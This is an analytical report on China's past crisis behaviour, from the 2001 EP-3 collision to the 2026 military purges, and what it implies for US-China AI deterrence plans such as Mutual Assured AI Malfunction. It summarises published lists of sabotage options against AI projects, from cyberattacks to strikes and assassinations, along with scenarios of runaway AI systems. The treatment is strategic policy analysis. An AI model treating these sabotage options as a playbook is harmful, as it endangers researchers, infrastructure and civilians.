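# China's record in crises and what it implies for AI deterrence and emergency channels

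## What AI deterrence plans assume about a crisis with China

An international crisis is a confrontation with high stakes, little time and a raised chance of armed conflict. The United States and China have had several since the Cold War ended. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan in 2001, and the two governments have repeatedly confronted each other over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. These episodes left a record of who makes decisions in Beijing under pressure, which warnings it issues, whether its officials take calls from Washington, and how it ends a confrontation.

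China's record in crises now matters for plans about artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match people at most mental work, and later superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at nearly everything. A state that built such systems well before its rivals might be able to dominate them. Some published plans for getting through this period safely would have the United States and China hold each other back with threats of sabotage. Others rely mainly on restraint and communication, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Both kinds of plan make assumptions about what China's leaders would do in an emergency.

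### Deterrence, compellence and crisis management

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening to harm it if it does. David Abecassis sets out the conditions for this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The deterring state needs a red line, meaning an act it is ready to answer with force or another severe response, and a way to detect when the rival crosses it. The rival must believe that the state is able to carry out the threat and willing to do so despite the harm to itself. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain by acting. The rival must also respond to harms and benefits, though it need not be perfectly rational. On this last condition, Abecassis thinks the AI debate should take more account of Chinese perceptions and tolerance for risk.

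Deterrence can work in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to leave the rival worse off even if the act succeeds, for instance through sanctions. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to cause escalation, provided it is credible.

Compellence is the use of threats or limited force to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. It is usually harder than deterrence because the rival has to back down publicly and on a schedule set by someone else, whereas a deterred state does nothing and can claim that it never meant to act. American and Chinese laboratories are already building more capable systems, so if Washington makes a threat to deter some final step, Beijing could easily interpret it as a demand to halt a programme under way.

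Crisis management is what the two sides do once a confrontation has begun and neither wants a war. They pass messages, establish what happened, restrain their forces and look for an off-ramp, a way to end the crisis that lets a side step back without open humiliation. This is in some tension with deterrence, because a threat is stronger when the rival fears that events could get out of hand, and crisis managers try to keep events under control.

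### The MAIM proposal

The best-known sabotage plan is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed it in early 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

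The argument assumes that China and the United States would each fear the other building superintelligence first. In a scenario where the United States is close and China is not, American control of the system would leave China facing an opponent that can develop new weapons faster than anyone can copy them, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. If the Americans lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Beijing would therefore have reason to act before the project was finished, as would Washington if China were ahead. The most dangerous moment is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement, because a small lead could then widen very quickly.

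The plan also assumes that advanced AI projects are vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the plan's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

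Sabotage under MAIM follows an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions that each side can recognise. It starts with espionage, since a state has to know what its rival is building. Next come covert operations that degrade training runs (the long computations that produce a model), then overt cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists actions China could take. The list begins with cyberattacks and deniable acts such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. It continues through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear detonations, including one high in the atmosphere that would wreck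 electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks these actions become much less likely as they become more severe.

Much of the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors consists of measures to control escalation. States would discuss their red lines and revise them over time. They would build data centres in remote areas, away from civilians. They would avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They would also accept checks on one another, such as verifying the location of advanced chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give each side the leverage to demand this openness. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version published in TIME for the general public, says that the United States must make its threat clear to rivals.

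The paper makes two claims, which critics say it blurs. One is a forecast that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or hold back their own for fear of sabotage, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as policy. The other is a recommendation that states preserve this mutual vulnerability as the safest option available. Evidence about China's conduct bears on both claims, but more directly on the forecast.

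### The logic as two inequalities

Consider first the state that is racing. Let *p* be the chance that its rival carries out the sabotage and that the sabotage succeeds, *D* the damage, and *V* the value of racing on. The threat deters if

p × D > V

Now take the state that makes the threat. Let *S* be what stopping the rival is worth to it, *r* the chance of retaliation and *C* the cost of that retaliation. It acts only if

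S > r × C

Strictly, *S* should be smaller the more likely the sabotage is to fail. The two conditions are connected because the racing state cannot observe *p* and has to estimate it, largely by guessing whether the other government believes the second inequality holds. Anything that makes retaliation look more likely or more damaging therefore lowers *p* and weakens the threat.

The first inequality is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose that if sabotage succeeds, the racer loses the whole prize *V* plus some further amount *K*, such as the money already spent. Then *D* equals *V* + *K*, and the threat deters only if *p* exceeds *V* / (*V* + *K*). If *K* is a quarter of the prize, the racer must see a more than 80 per cent chance that sabotage will be attempted and succeed. If *K* is as large as the prize, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If sabotage takes away only the project,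 *K* is close to zero and the racer must be almost certain that sabotage will happen and succeed.

This arithmetic underlies an objection from RAND, the American policy research organisation. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) noted that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, since the programme is gone in both cases. The state may therefore see little reason not to race and hope to avoid sabotage. Abecassis goes further, arguing that sabotage would probably only delay a project. In that case *D* may be smaller than *V*, and even certain sabotage would not deter. To make *D* large enough, a state would have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would shift MAIM from deterrence by denial to the more dangerous deterrence by punishment.

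*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model published in December 2025, shows how a nuclear first strike differs from a race to AGI. In the model, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, *D* is here the destruction that follows if the strike fails, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If *I* is ignored, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success requires a prize as large as the destruction risked; at 10 per cent, the prize must be nine times as large. In the AGI race, no second strike threatens the racer and waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, so the expected size of the disaster drops out of the calculation. One can read MAIM as a deliberate attempt to put it back.

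### Objections and the reply

A threat can work only if each side can see what the other is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that this is difficult with AI. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are much harder to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold distinguishes two errors. In a false positive, Washington sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, wrongly concludes that China is racing to build superintelligence, and orders sabotage. In a false negative, Washington misses a real attempt. Arnold also worries about the spying itself, because an agent monitoring a rival's progress is hard to tell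 apart from one stealing its secrets.

Abecassis adds that the plan is circular because the threat of sabotage is meant to produce transparency, yet a state needs transparency to know when the threat applies. A rival can also approach a red line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

There is little evidence on whether sabotage would work. Abecassis observes that developers can restart a corrupted training run from the last good copy. He says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, affected only about 11 per cent of vulnerable centrifuges. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but did not stop. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related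 targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney disagrees at least in part, because computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places.

A state might also be too frightened to carry out its threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable red line, visible attacks, clear attribution (knowing who carried out an attack) and forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. They find each one missing or doubtful in the AI case. Their most serious point, which concerns the second inequality, is that China might well prefer living with an American lead to risking nuclear retaliation. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

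If the threat is believed, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues expect it to be dangerous for a different reason. With no obvious threshold for attack, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this could get worse if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage infeasible, because the deterrence regime would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

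Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of these objections. They say much of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They reject comparisons with MAD because MAIM works by preemption, so it needs neither a surviving retaliatory force nor attribution. The prospect of sabotage deters a state even if it can't tell who the saboteur would be. They expect recursive AI self-improvement to take months or years, long enough for a rival to notice and respond. They also think vague red lines can be useful. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tried to find out. If all other communication fails, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed".

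The reply handles the comparison to MAD fairly well, but it does not resolve the second inequality, since a state that strikes first must still fear retaliation. It also claims that sabotage can be both unattributable and a message, which is hard to reconcile. Sabotage that nobody can attribute may well frighten a developer, but it is a poor message because the recipient does not know who sent it or whose line it has crossed, and may not even know that the failure was deliberate. To send the message, the saboteur has to be identifiable, and therefore risks retaliation again.

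Delaney reduces the dispute to three claims. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China will expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that its attacks will delay American development by at least six months at about 60 per cent. If they do, he thinks it about 60 per cent likely that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. On these estimates, the chance that all three claims hold is about 25 per cent. That result is sensitive to the last two figures, which are estimates of behaviour in a crisis. If both were 80 per cent, the result would be about 45 per cent, and if both were 40 per cent, it would be about 11 per cent.

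### Six assumptions about behaviour

The inequalities and the reply omit much about how governments act. Six assumptions must roughly hold for a sabotage threat to restrain a rival without causing a war.

The first assumption is that each side reads the other's signals correctly. The racing state has to estimate *p* from speeches, military movements and perhaps a damaged training run. If it mistakes a warning for routine rhetoric, or an accident for an attack, its estimate will be wrong.

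The second assumption is that each side believes the other's threats. A threat that Beijing intends to carry out will not deter Washington if Washington thinks it is a bluff. Delaney acknowledges that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little, and that American officials may discount the next one.

The third assumption is that retaliation stays limited. The threatening state decides whether to act using its own estimate of *C*. If it expects a cyberattack in return and gets a missile strike, the escalation ladder has failed to keep retaliation limited. A state that expects the missile strike from the start may never act, and its rival may guess this.

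The fourth assumption is that when one side calls, an official with the authority to say something useful will answer. Arnold's false positive is the kind of mistake that a conversation could correct before anyone gives an order, and Hendrycks and Khoja count on continuing dialogue to make vague red lines clearer.

The fifth assumption is that governments can decide fast enough. Abecassis fears that recursive AI self-improvement could outrun any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja allow months or years. A government that needs weeks to agree on a position could respond in time on the longer timetable but not on a very short one.

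The sixth assumption is that each side can back down. Yielding to a threat means losing prestige abroad and authority at home, a loss we can call *H*. The racing state then gives way only if *p* × *D* exceeds *V* + *H*, so a public ultimatum can raise both the threatened harm and the loss from complying. Delaney sees the same problem for Washington, which might look weak if it submitted to Chinese threats, and suggests that an American government could attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns.

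### Plans that rely on restraint and communication

Several published alternatives drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and add further confidence-building measures. But his plan relies mainly on resilience, because he doubts that there is enough trust for promises alone to work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem harder to knock out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint is in America's own interest, because the United States would probably suffer enormous harm in a preventive war with a near-equal even if it won.

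Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw on Cold War arms control. They doubt that the time for AI treaties has come and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation without setting limits. An emergency line is one such measure. Countries can set one up with little trust, but they need well-established institutional habits to use it. These plans do not depend on the second assumption in its MAIM form, because they make no sabotage threat that the other side must believe. They still need signals that the other side understands and, where they rely on emergency calls, officials who answer.

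American thinking is also moving toward policies that would make MAIM harder to sustain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for credible commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals an American model or attacks AI infrastructure. In the terms used above, these commitments would raise *r* × *C* for China, deterring the sabotage by which MAIM is supposed to restrain Washington.

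### Why past crises count as evidence

Nobody can look up the true values of *p*, *r* or *H*, because they depend on what leaders believe and how their institutions work. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A Chinese decision about AI sabotage would pass through the Communist Party leadership and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, and both have faced the United States in emergencies. Direct evidence is scarce. Abecassis remarked in April 2025 that, export controls aside, no threats or sabotage to stop AI progress had yet appeared.

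The record is a limited guide because there are few cases, and China's leadership and military strength have changed greatly since 1999. The sample is also skewed, since a threat that quietly worked may have left no crisis to study. Fujimoto and Benz quote two historians of nuclear strategy, Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who observe that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". Not every case resembles AI sabotage, either. The embassy bombing and the aircraft collision are most useful for understanding how Beijing handles a sudden event of disputed cause, which is how a failed training run or a runaway AI system might first appear. The Taiwan crises involve deliberate signals over a stake that Beijing had named in advance, whereas its view of AI is less settled. Foreign threats against China's nuclear programme come closest to MAIM, because a rival considered destroying a strategic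 technology before China could finish it.

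## Who decides in Beijing during a crisis, and by what rules

A threat or an emergency call from Washington can change what China does only if it reaches someone with the authority to make a decision, and few people in Beijing have that authority. The Communist Party controls both foreign policy and the armed forces. Its highest body is the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, drawn from a Politburo of about two dozen. Xi Jinping leads both as general secretary and also chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the PLA. The ministries, including the Foreign Ministry, belong to a separate hierarchy under the State Council, China's cabinet.

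### How a report travels upward

If a Chinese fighter collided with an American aircraft over the South China Sea, the pilot's unit could report it to headquarters quickly. Contingency plans that the Central Military Commission approved in 2006 allow divisions and regiments, in some circumstances, to skip the next level of command when they report a crisis. Senior commanders can also skip levels when they send orders down. *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (Johnston 2016) describes these rules, based on Chinese military writings and conversations with Chinese specialists.

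The report then goes to one of five theatre commands, the regional headquarters that replaced the military regions in 2016. Before then, PLA planners were still debating how much a region should handle by itself. In one model, a zone's command office handled any crisis confined to that zone, and only a wider crisis went to national headquarters. Johnston found it unclear how far the PLA had gone in choosing between models. Local commanders probably have little freedom outside China's borders, since forces operating there would need permission from the highest decision-makers, according to a PLA study of border disputes.

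In Beijing, the military report goes to the PLA's central staff. When Johnston wrote, this was the General Staff Department, which had an emergency office on duty around the clock. Its main successor is the Joint Staff Department under the CMC. Meanwhile, the Foreign Ministry hears about the collision from American diplomats and from China's embassy in Washington. The party's departments for propaganda and for relations with foreign parties may also have a role.

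These hierarchies coordinate poorly unless the Standing Committee tells them to. The CMC does not take direction from the State Council on foreign or military policy, so a ministry that wants a warship moved has to persuade the party's top leaders to order it. Even the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning ministry, could coordinate the agency that ran the coast guard but had no authority over the navy. A Chinese foreign minister therefore cannot promise Washington that the PLA will hold back unless someone above him has already ordered it to.

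The Chinese security analyst Zhang Tuosheng described the upper part of the chain in a 2011 article, *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. In his account, the Politburo Standing Committee has the final say. Below it, policy is made by the Central Military Commission (CMC) or by party committees called leading groups, which cover foreign affairs, national security and Taiwan. The Foreign Ministry, the General Staff and the leading groups' offices are supposed to prepare contingency plans and recommend a response.

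According to the specialists Johnston cites, the leaders often received information about a problem without recommendations for handling it. They had to judge whether the information was credible, debate what was at stake and work out the options before choosing one. This may well have been the longest delay in the process, particularly when the leaders were also trying to reach a consensus. Implementation was also delayed, because no body below the Standing Committee could make the military, ministries and party departments carry out a decision together.

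A deal struck by officials below the top leaders may not last. In September 1969, after serious border clashes, the Chinese and Soviet premiers met at Beijing airport and agreed to ease the conflict and leave the border as it was. Zhang Tuosheng writes that both countries' top leaders did not support the agreement, and it failed.

### The principles Chinese experts adopted

Chinese specialists have written a great deal about how leaders should behave in a crisis, much of it based on American work. Senior Colonel Hu Ping of the General Staff compiled an early list of principles in 1992, mostly from American sources, and some in the PLA complained that it was too Western. Other Chinese scholars used it anyway. By 2007 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and a Chinese institute connected to military intelligence had both accepted a version of the list:

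- Communicate clearly and constantly, and make demands specific.
- Set limited goals and be prepared to drop unlimited ones.
- Keep military options flexible, respond symmetrically and do not use force lightly.
- Avoid ideological positions and do not threaten the other side's basic values.
- Show restraint, even when provoked.
- Issue no ultimatums, and let the adversary back down without losing face.
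- Divide large issues into smaller, manageable ones.
- Think ahead about unintended consequences.

Johnston finds that the Chinese literature routinely cites these principles or variants of them. A sabotage threat over AI would violate several of them, because it is an ultimatum without an agreed red line, and making it publicly would leave Beijing little chance to save face. A private request for a narrow step that both sides could check would fit them much better, and Chinese crisis specialists would recognise it.

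However, an American official who proposes "crisis management" to calm a situation may be talking to someone who takes the term to mean bargaining under pressure. Chinese specialists commonly define it as using diplomatic, military and economic means to gain an advantageous position, from which a state can reduce tension and make its adversary compromise without losing control. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, comments on this literature shortly after the party congress of October 2022. In it, Amanda Hsiao, then an analyst at the International Crisis Group, concludes that the Chinese goal is not necessarily to de-escalate, but may be to advance China's interests while avoiding military conflict, an approach Zhang Tuosheng calls "fighting without breaking".

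Chinese experts also cite a Chinese axiom, "just, advantageous, restrained" (*youli, youli, youjie*). It dates from the war against Japan, when the Communists and the ruling Kuomintang were fighting each other while trying to cooperate against the invader. "Just" means acting only in self-defence, while reserving the right to strike back. "Advantageous" means preparing fully and fighting to win, but without goals so ambitious that they cause needless losses. "Restrained" means not pursuing the enemy to total defeat and not escalating after repelling an attack.

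Johnston is unsure how much the axiom constrains leaders. They might use it to justify whatever they have done, or to defend a concession at home after making enough demands to satisfy the public. The second use would help to end a crisis by giving them a respectable reason to stop. But the axiom also permits retaliation. If Washington sabotaged a Chinese data centre, it would have struck first, and Beijing could describe almost any reply as self-defence. That should raise an American planner's estimate of *r*, the chance of retaliation.

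Some Chinese strategists question whether the borrowed principles fully bind China. Many of them see China as weaker than the United States, and some argue that a weaker state needs more freedom of manoeuvre and should be less bound by the rules. Others favour hiding China's capabilities so that the stronger side overestimates them, which conflicts with the advice to communicate clearly. China's relative power has grown since Johnston collected these arguments, but its strategists could easily revive them if China fell behind in AI.

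### When the principles lapse

The most important exception concerns core interests, Beijing's term for matters on which it says it will not compromise. Wang Yong, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, lists national dignity, territorial integrity and national unity as questions that allow no concessions. He and a co-author argue that once a crisis threatens core interests, the standard principles of crisis management no longer apply and China should use resolute methods, including military force if necessary. They add that China should still show enough restraint not to threaten the adversary's own core interests.

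Yu Qiaohua, a crisis-management specialist at the same university, has a longer list that also includes long-term national development, the stability of political power and ethnic unity. These categories are broad enough to cover many disputes, and judging whether AI falls under them requires evidence about Beijing's AI policy.

These are scholars' arguments, not orders, and it is uncertain how far China's leaders accept them. China's past behaviour gives some support to the general pattern. Using the International Crisis Behavior database, which then covered crises up to 2007, Johnston found that violence was China's main response in 50 per cent of the crises where the main threat was to territory and in 33 per cent of the others. The difference is modest and based on few cases, the most recent of which is the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–96.

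Even so, the exception is a serious problem for MAIM. The principles that would help Beijing back down, such as limited goals and restraint under provocation, could stop applying just when an American threat became severe enough to work. The limit that Wang and his co-author retain might offer some protection. Their reasoning would count against attacking America's leading AI project if Beijing thought Washington regarded it as vital to national survival. But a Chinese leader who saw the same project as a threat to the party's rule might not accept that reasoning.

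### Criticism from Chinese experts and the National Security Commission

The harshest criticism of how China makes decisions in a crisis comes from Chinese specialists. Scholars at China's National Defense University wrote that the country lacked an up-to-date structure for preventing threats or coordinating a response. They worried that slow decisions would let a crisis grow until diplomacy could no longer contain it, or until the United States intervened to China's disadvantage.

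The party had tried to fix this in 2000 by creating a National Security Leading Small Group, which brought the main security bureaucracies together under the general secretary. The group was a disappointment because it had no legal standing, no clear lines of authority and no detailed plans. Such groups are temporary by design, so it was also poor at preserving lessons from one crisis to the next. Another proposal was to have one member of the Standing Committee coordinate national security, but experts expected his colleagues to resist losing authority. The PLA would also object to anything that weakened its direct access to the top leader.

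University scholars therefore proposed a permanent committee that would include the whole Standing Committee and have its own crisis planners. They also wanted a specialised unit to combine intelligence from the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. In 2013 the party created something similar, the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. According to early reports, it had bureaus for strategy, intelligence and crisis management. Its remit covered eleven kinds of security, including military, information, and science and technology security, so an AI emergency would fall within it, at least on paper.

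The commission first met in April 2014, but as late as mid-2015 Johnston's Chinese contacts consistently told him that it was neither fully staffed nor working as a decision-making body. Its members seemed to come from the same fifteen or sixteen institutions as before. On paper, though, it put the general secretary, who outranks every minister and general, in charge of national security decisions. Day-to-day management was supposed to pass from the party's Foreign Affairs Office to its General Office, whose head had the rank to deal with the CMC's senior officers. Some of Johnston's contacts still expected the state councillor responsible for foreign affairs to be a key contact for foreign governments in a crisis.

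### Does a dominant leader make decisions faster?

Under the reforms of 2015–16, Xi strengthened the Central Military Commission's "chairman responsibility system", which gives its chairman sole leadership, and removed rival and potentially disloyal officers. Kamphausen (2023) writes in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* that Xi has more influence over military affairs than any recent predecessor.

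There is a good argument that concentrating authority in Xi saves time. Chinese experts blamed earlier delays on a collective leadership seeking consensus in a system built for a stronger leader. Xi can settle a dispute between the Foreign Ministry and the PLA by himself, and he can commit both institutions when he speaks to an American president. No other Chinese official can do that with the same confidence.

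The opposing argument is that information can be distorted and time lost before Xi decides. Hsiao's co-author Sungmin Cho thinks that after the 2022 congress few officials would dare tell Xi honestly about the harm done by "wolf-warrior diplomacy", China's combative style towards foreign critics. An officer whose pilot caused a collision has even more reason to slant his report. Subordinates may also avoid any step that Xi could later condemn and refer more questions to him, which would cancel out the time saved by quicker decisions at the top.

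Chinese history gives some support to this worry. Zhang Tuosheng judged that crisis decisions suffered badly during the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976), when very few people took part and Mao Zedong made the final choice alone. He credited the later return to collective and institutional decision-making with improving China's crisis management. Hsiao infers that because Xi has reversed this trend, Beijing is likely to handle near-term crises more confrontationally.

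The evidence on both sides is indirect. The argument that Xi can decide quickly is based on an organisation chart, while the argument that frightened subordinates will delay or distort bad news is based on the political climate and a comparison with a much more chaotic period. The two arguments could both be right, since Xi can probably decide faster than the old Standing Committee once he has a clear account of events, but he may wait longer for that account and should trust it less. This matters a good deal for AI because the official who has to report that a Chinese system is out of control may be the one who approved it.

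### The Central Military Commission after the purges

The Central Military Commission that took office in 2022 had Xi and six officers. Five of the six had been purged by January 2026, according to *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a Japanese commentary on the news aggregator HeadTopics. That month the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the Joint Staff Department. CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported that state media confirmed Zhang's removal in August. In September the Politburo expelled both men from the party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

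Xi and General Zhang Shengmin are now the only members left on the CMC. In late October the Central Committee, the party's larger leadership body, promoted Zhang to the Politburo, which had lost all its military representatives. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) describes him as the CMC's vice-chairman, with a role in enforcing discipline in the armed forces. Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of New York Times reporting, notes that he has little experience commanding operations. He spent decades as a political officer and then investigated corruption.

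The purge extended beyond the CMC. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that the October meeting confirmed penalties for 34 full or alternate members of the Central Committee, and that only 162 of its 205 full members attended. According to the Japanese commentary, the vacant posts include chief of the Joint Staff and director of political work, with deputies standing in. It adds that the party's next regular opportunity to fill the CMC is the Central Committee meeting before next autumn's party congress.

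The PLA as a whole is probably not paralysed, although the commentary describes the commission as effectively so. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. Three Taiwanese officials quoted in the New York Times reporting thought the campaign would keep the PLA occupied with its own affairs. Yet in November a Taiwanese security official said that dozens of Chinese warships had held unannounced exercises in recent weeks. The forces can evidently still operate, and the damage is mainly to the small group that would advise Xi during an emergency.

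UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo* cites analysts quoted in the Japan Times who concluded that political reliability now counts for more than combat experience in the high command. This affects who could usefully take an American call. The defence minister, Dong Jun, is the obvious counterpart for the US defence secretary, but he has no seat on the CMC. The acting head of the Joint Staff may know where the ships and aircraft are, but he lacks a confirmed position from which to make commitments. Zhang Shengmin has the rank and probably the access to Xi, but little operational background.

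Few of the officers appointed to the CMC in 2022 had ever interacted with US officials, according to Joel Wuthnow, an analyst at the US National Defense University, and most of that group has since gone. An officer who has seen so many superiors removed also has little to gain from an unauthorised conversation with a foreign government. Diplomats are more used to talking to foreign governments, but they cannot direct the PLA. Any call that needs a military decision in response will probably have to reach Xi.

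One sign of a possible correction is a party decision published on 1 November, which again stressed collective leadership and warned against individuals placing themselves above the organisation. The Japanese commentary suggests this could be a concession to help Xi secure another term. Xi still has no experienced commander beside him.

### A crisis that unfolds in hours

In the first hours of a crisis, duty officers and standing plans are likely to matter more than the leadership's considered view. The PLA plans for border incidents, terrorism, domestic unrest, and natural or human-made disasters, but an AI emergency does not fit neatly into any of these categories. If a training run failed at a Chinese company, the first report would probably go to a civilian ministry, while the PLA might separately detect signs of an American cyber operation. Xi could then receive one account of a malfunction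 and another of an attack. He would have few experienced commanders to help him compare them, and any delay would leave less time to consult Washington.

A sabotage threat with a deadline of a few hours is therefore unlikely to deter Beijing. China's leaders would have to receive the demand, believe it, agree on a response and get an order to the laboratory. Washington could mistake their silence during that time for defiance and carry out the threat. A warning weeks earlier, while the project was still some way from the red line, would be more likely to work. If recursive self-improvement took days, rather than the months or years that MAIM's supporters expect, that warning would have to come before the crisis began.

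An emergency call is more likely to work if the caller asks for something the person answering is allowed to do. A duty officer can record technical details, confirm receipt and wake a superior, and could perhaps connect engineers on both sides. Chinese specialists have suggested direct links between the two militaries' operations departments. A National Defense University study found direct contact between top leaders more effective at limiting escalation than military deterrence or sanctions alone. Neither kind of link would let a duty officer suspend a training run or order a cyber unit to stand down. For either to happen within hours, Xi would have to approve the conditions for it in advance.

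## Accidents that became crises in 1999 and 2001

The Belgrade embassy bombing of May 1999 and the EP-3 collision of April 2001 both involved American forces and killed Chinese citizens, and Washington called both accidents. The collision is better documented because negotiators from both countries have described it in detail.

### The first day of the EP-3 crisis

On 1 April 2001, two Chinese naval fighters intercepted an American EP-3 in international airspace about 70 miles off Hainan. The EP-3 is a slow, four-engined propeller plane that collects electronic signals. At 9:07 a.m., one of the fighters, flown by Wang Wei, collided with it and fell into the sea. Searchers never found Wang. The American plane dropped thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. At 9:33 he landed it at Lingshui, a Chinese naval air base, with all 24 crew alive. The Congressional Research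 Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), which takes these times from a Chinese announcement, concluded that Wang had probably misjudged a close pass. Beijing has always maintained that the EP-3 suddenly turned into his plane.

Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, heard the news that morning and tried to reach the Foreign Ministry. He recalls in The Wire China's oral history *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that the ministry was not accepting the embassy's calls. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official for East Asia, gives a partial explanation in *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. He later heard that most of China's senior leaders, including President Jiang Zemin, had been out of town planting trees for Arbor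 Day. The government also seemed to have no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations centre.

At three in the afternoon, while the embassy was still waiting, the US Pacific Command published a short statement on its website describing what had happened and asking for the safe return of the plane and crew. Tang (2009), the Chinese foreign minister at the time, complains in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* that the statement did not mention the Chinese pilot. Johnson confirms that the Chinese resented the public statement and thought the matter should be handled at a much higher level, perhaps between presidents.

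Assistant foreign minister Zhou Wenzhong finally met Prueher that evening. Johnson puts the meeting at seven o'clock, while Prueher puts it at about nine. The later time is more likely, since Johnson also describes the wait as almost twelve hours and US officials told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that it took almost half a day to find anyone to talk to. Zhou accused the Americans of invading Chinese airspace, ramming the fighter and landing without permission, and he demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher rejected every point. Beijing announced the collision to the public at around ten, some 13 hours after it happened, and blamed the United States.

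### Two days of argument about fault

Zhou and Prueher met again on the evening of 2 April but made no progress. Late that night, Beijing time, President George W. Bush complained publicly that China had been slow to let American officials see the crew. The Foreign Ministry had promised access for that day, but when the American defence attaché, Neal Sealock, reached Hainan, the Chinese officer in charge turned him away. Sealock saw the crew at around midnight on 3 April, more than 60 hours after they had landed. Johnson concluded that the Foreign Ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the military, which one would expect given the separate party and state hierarchies.

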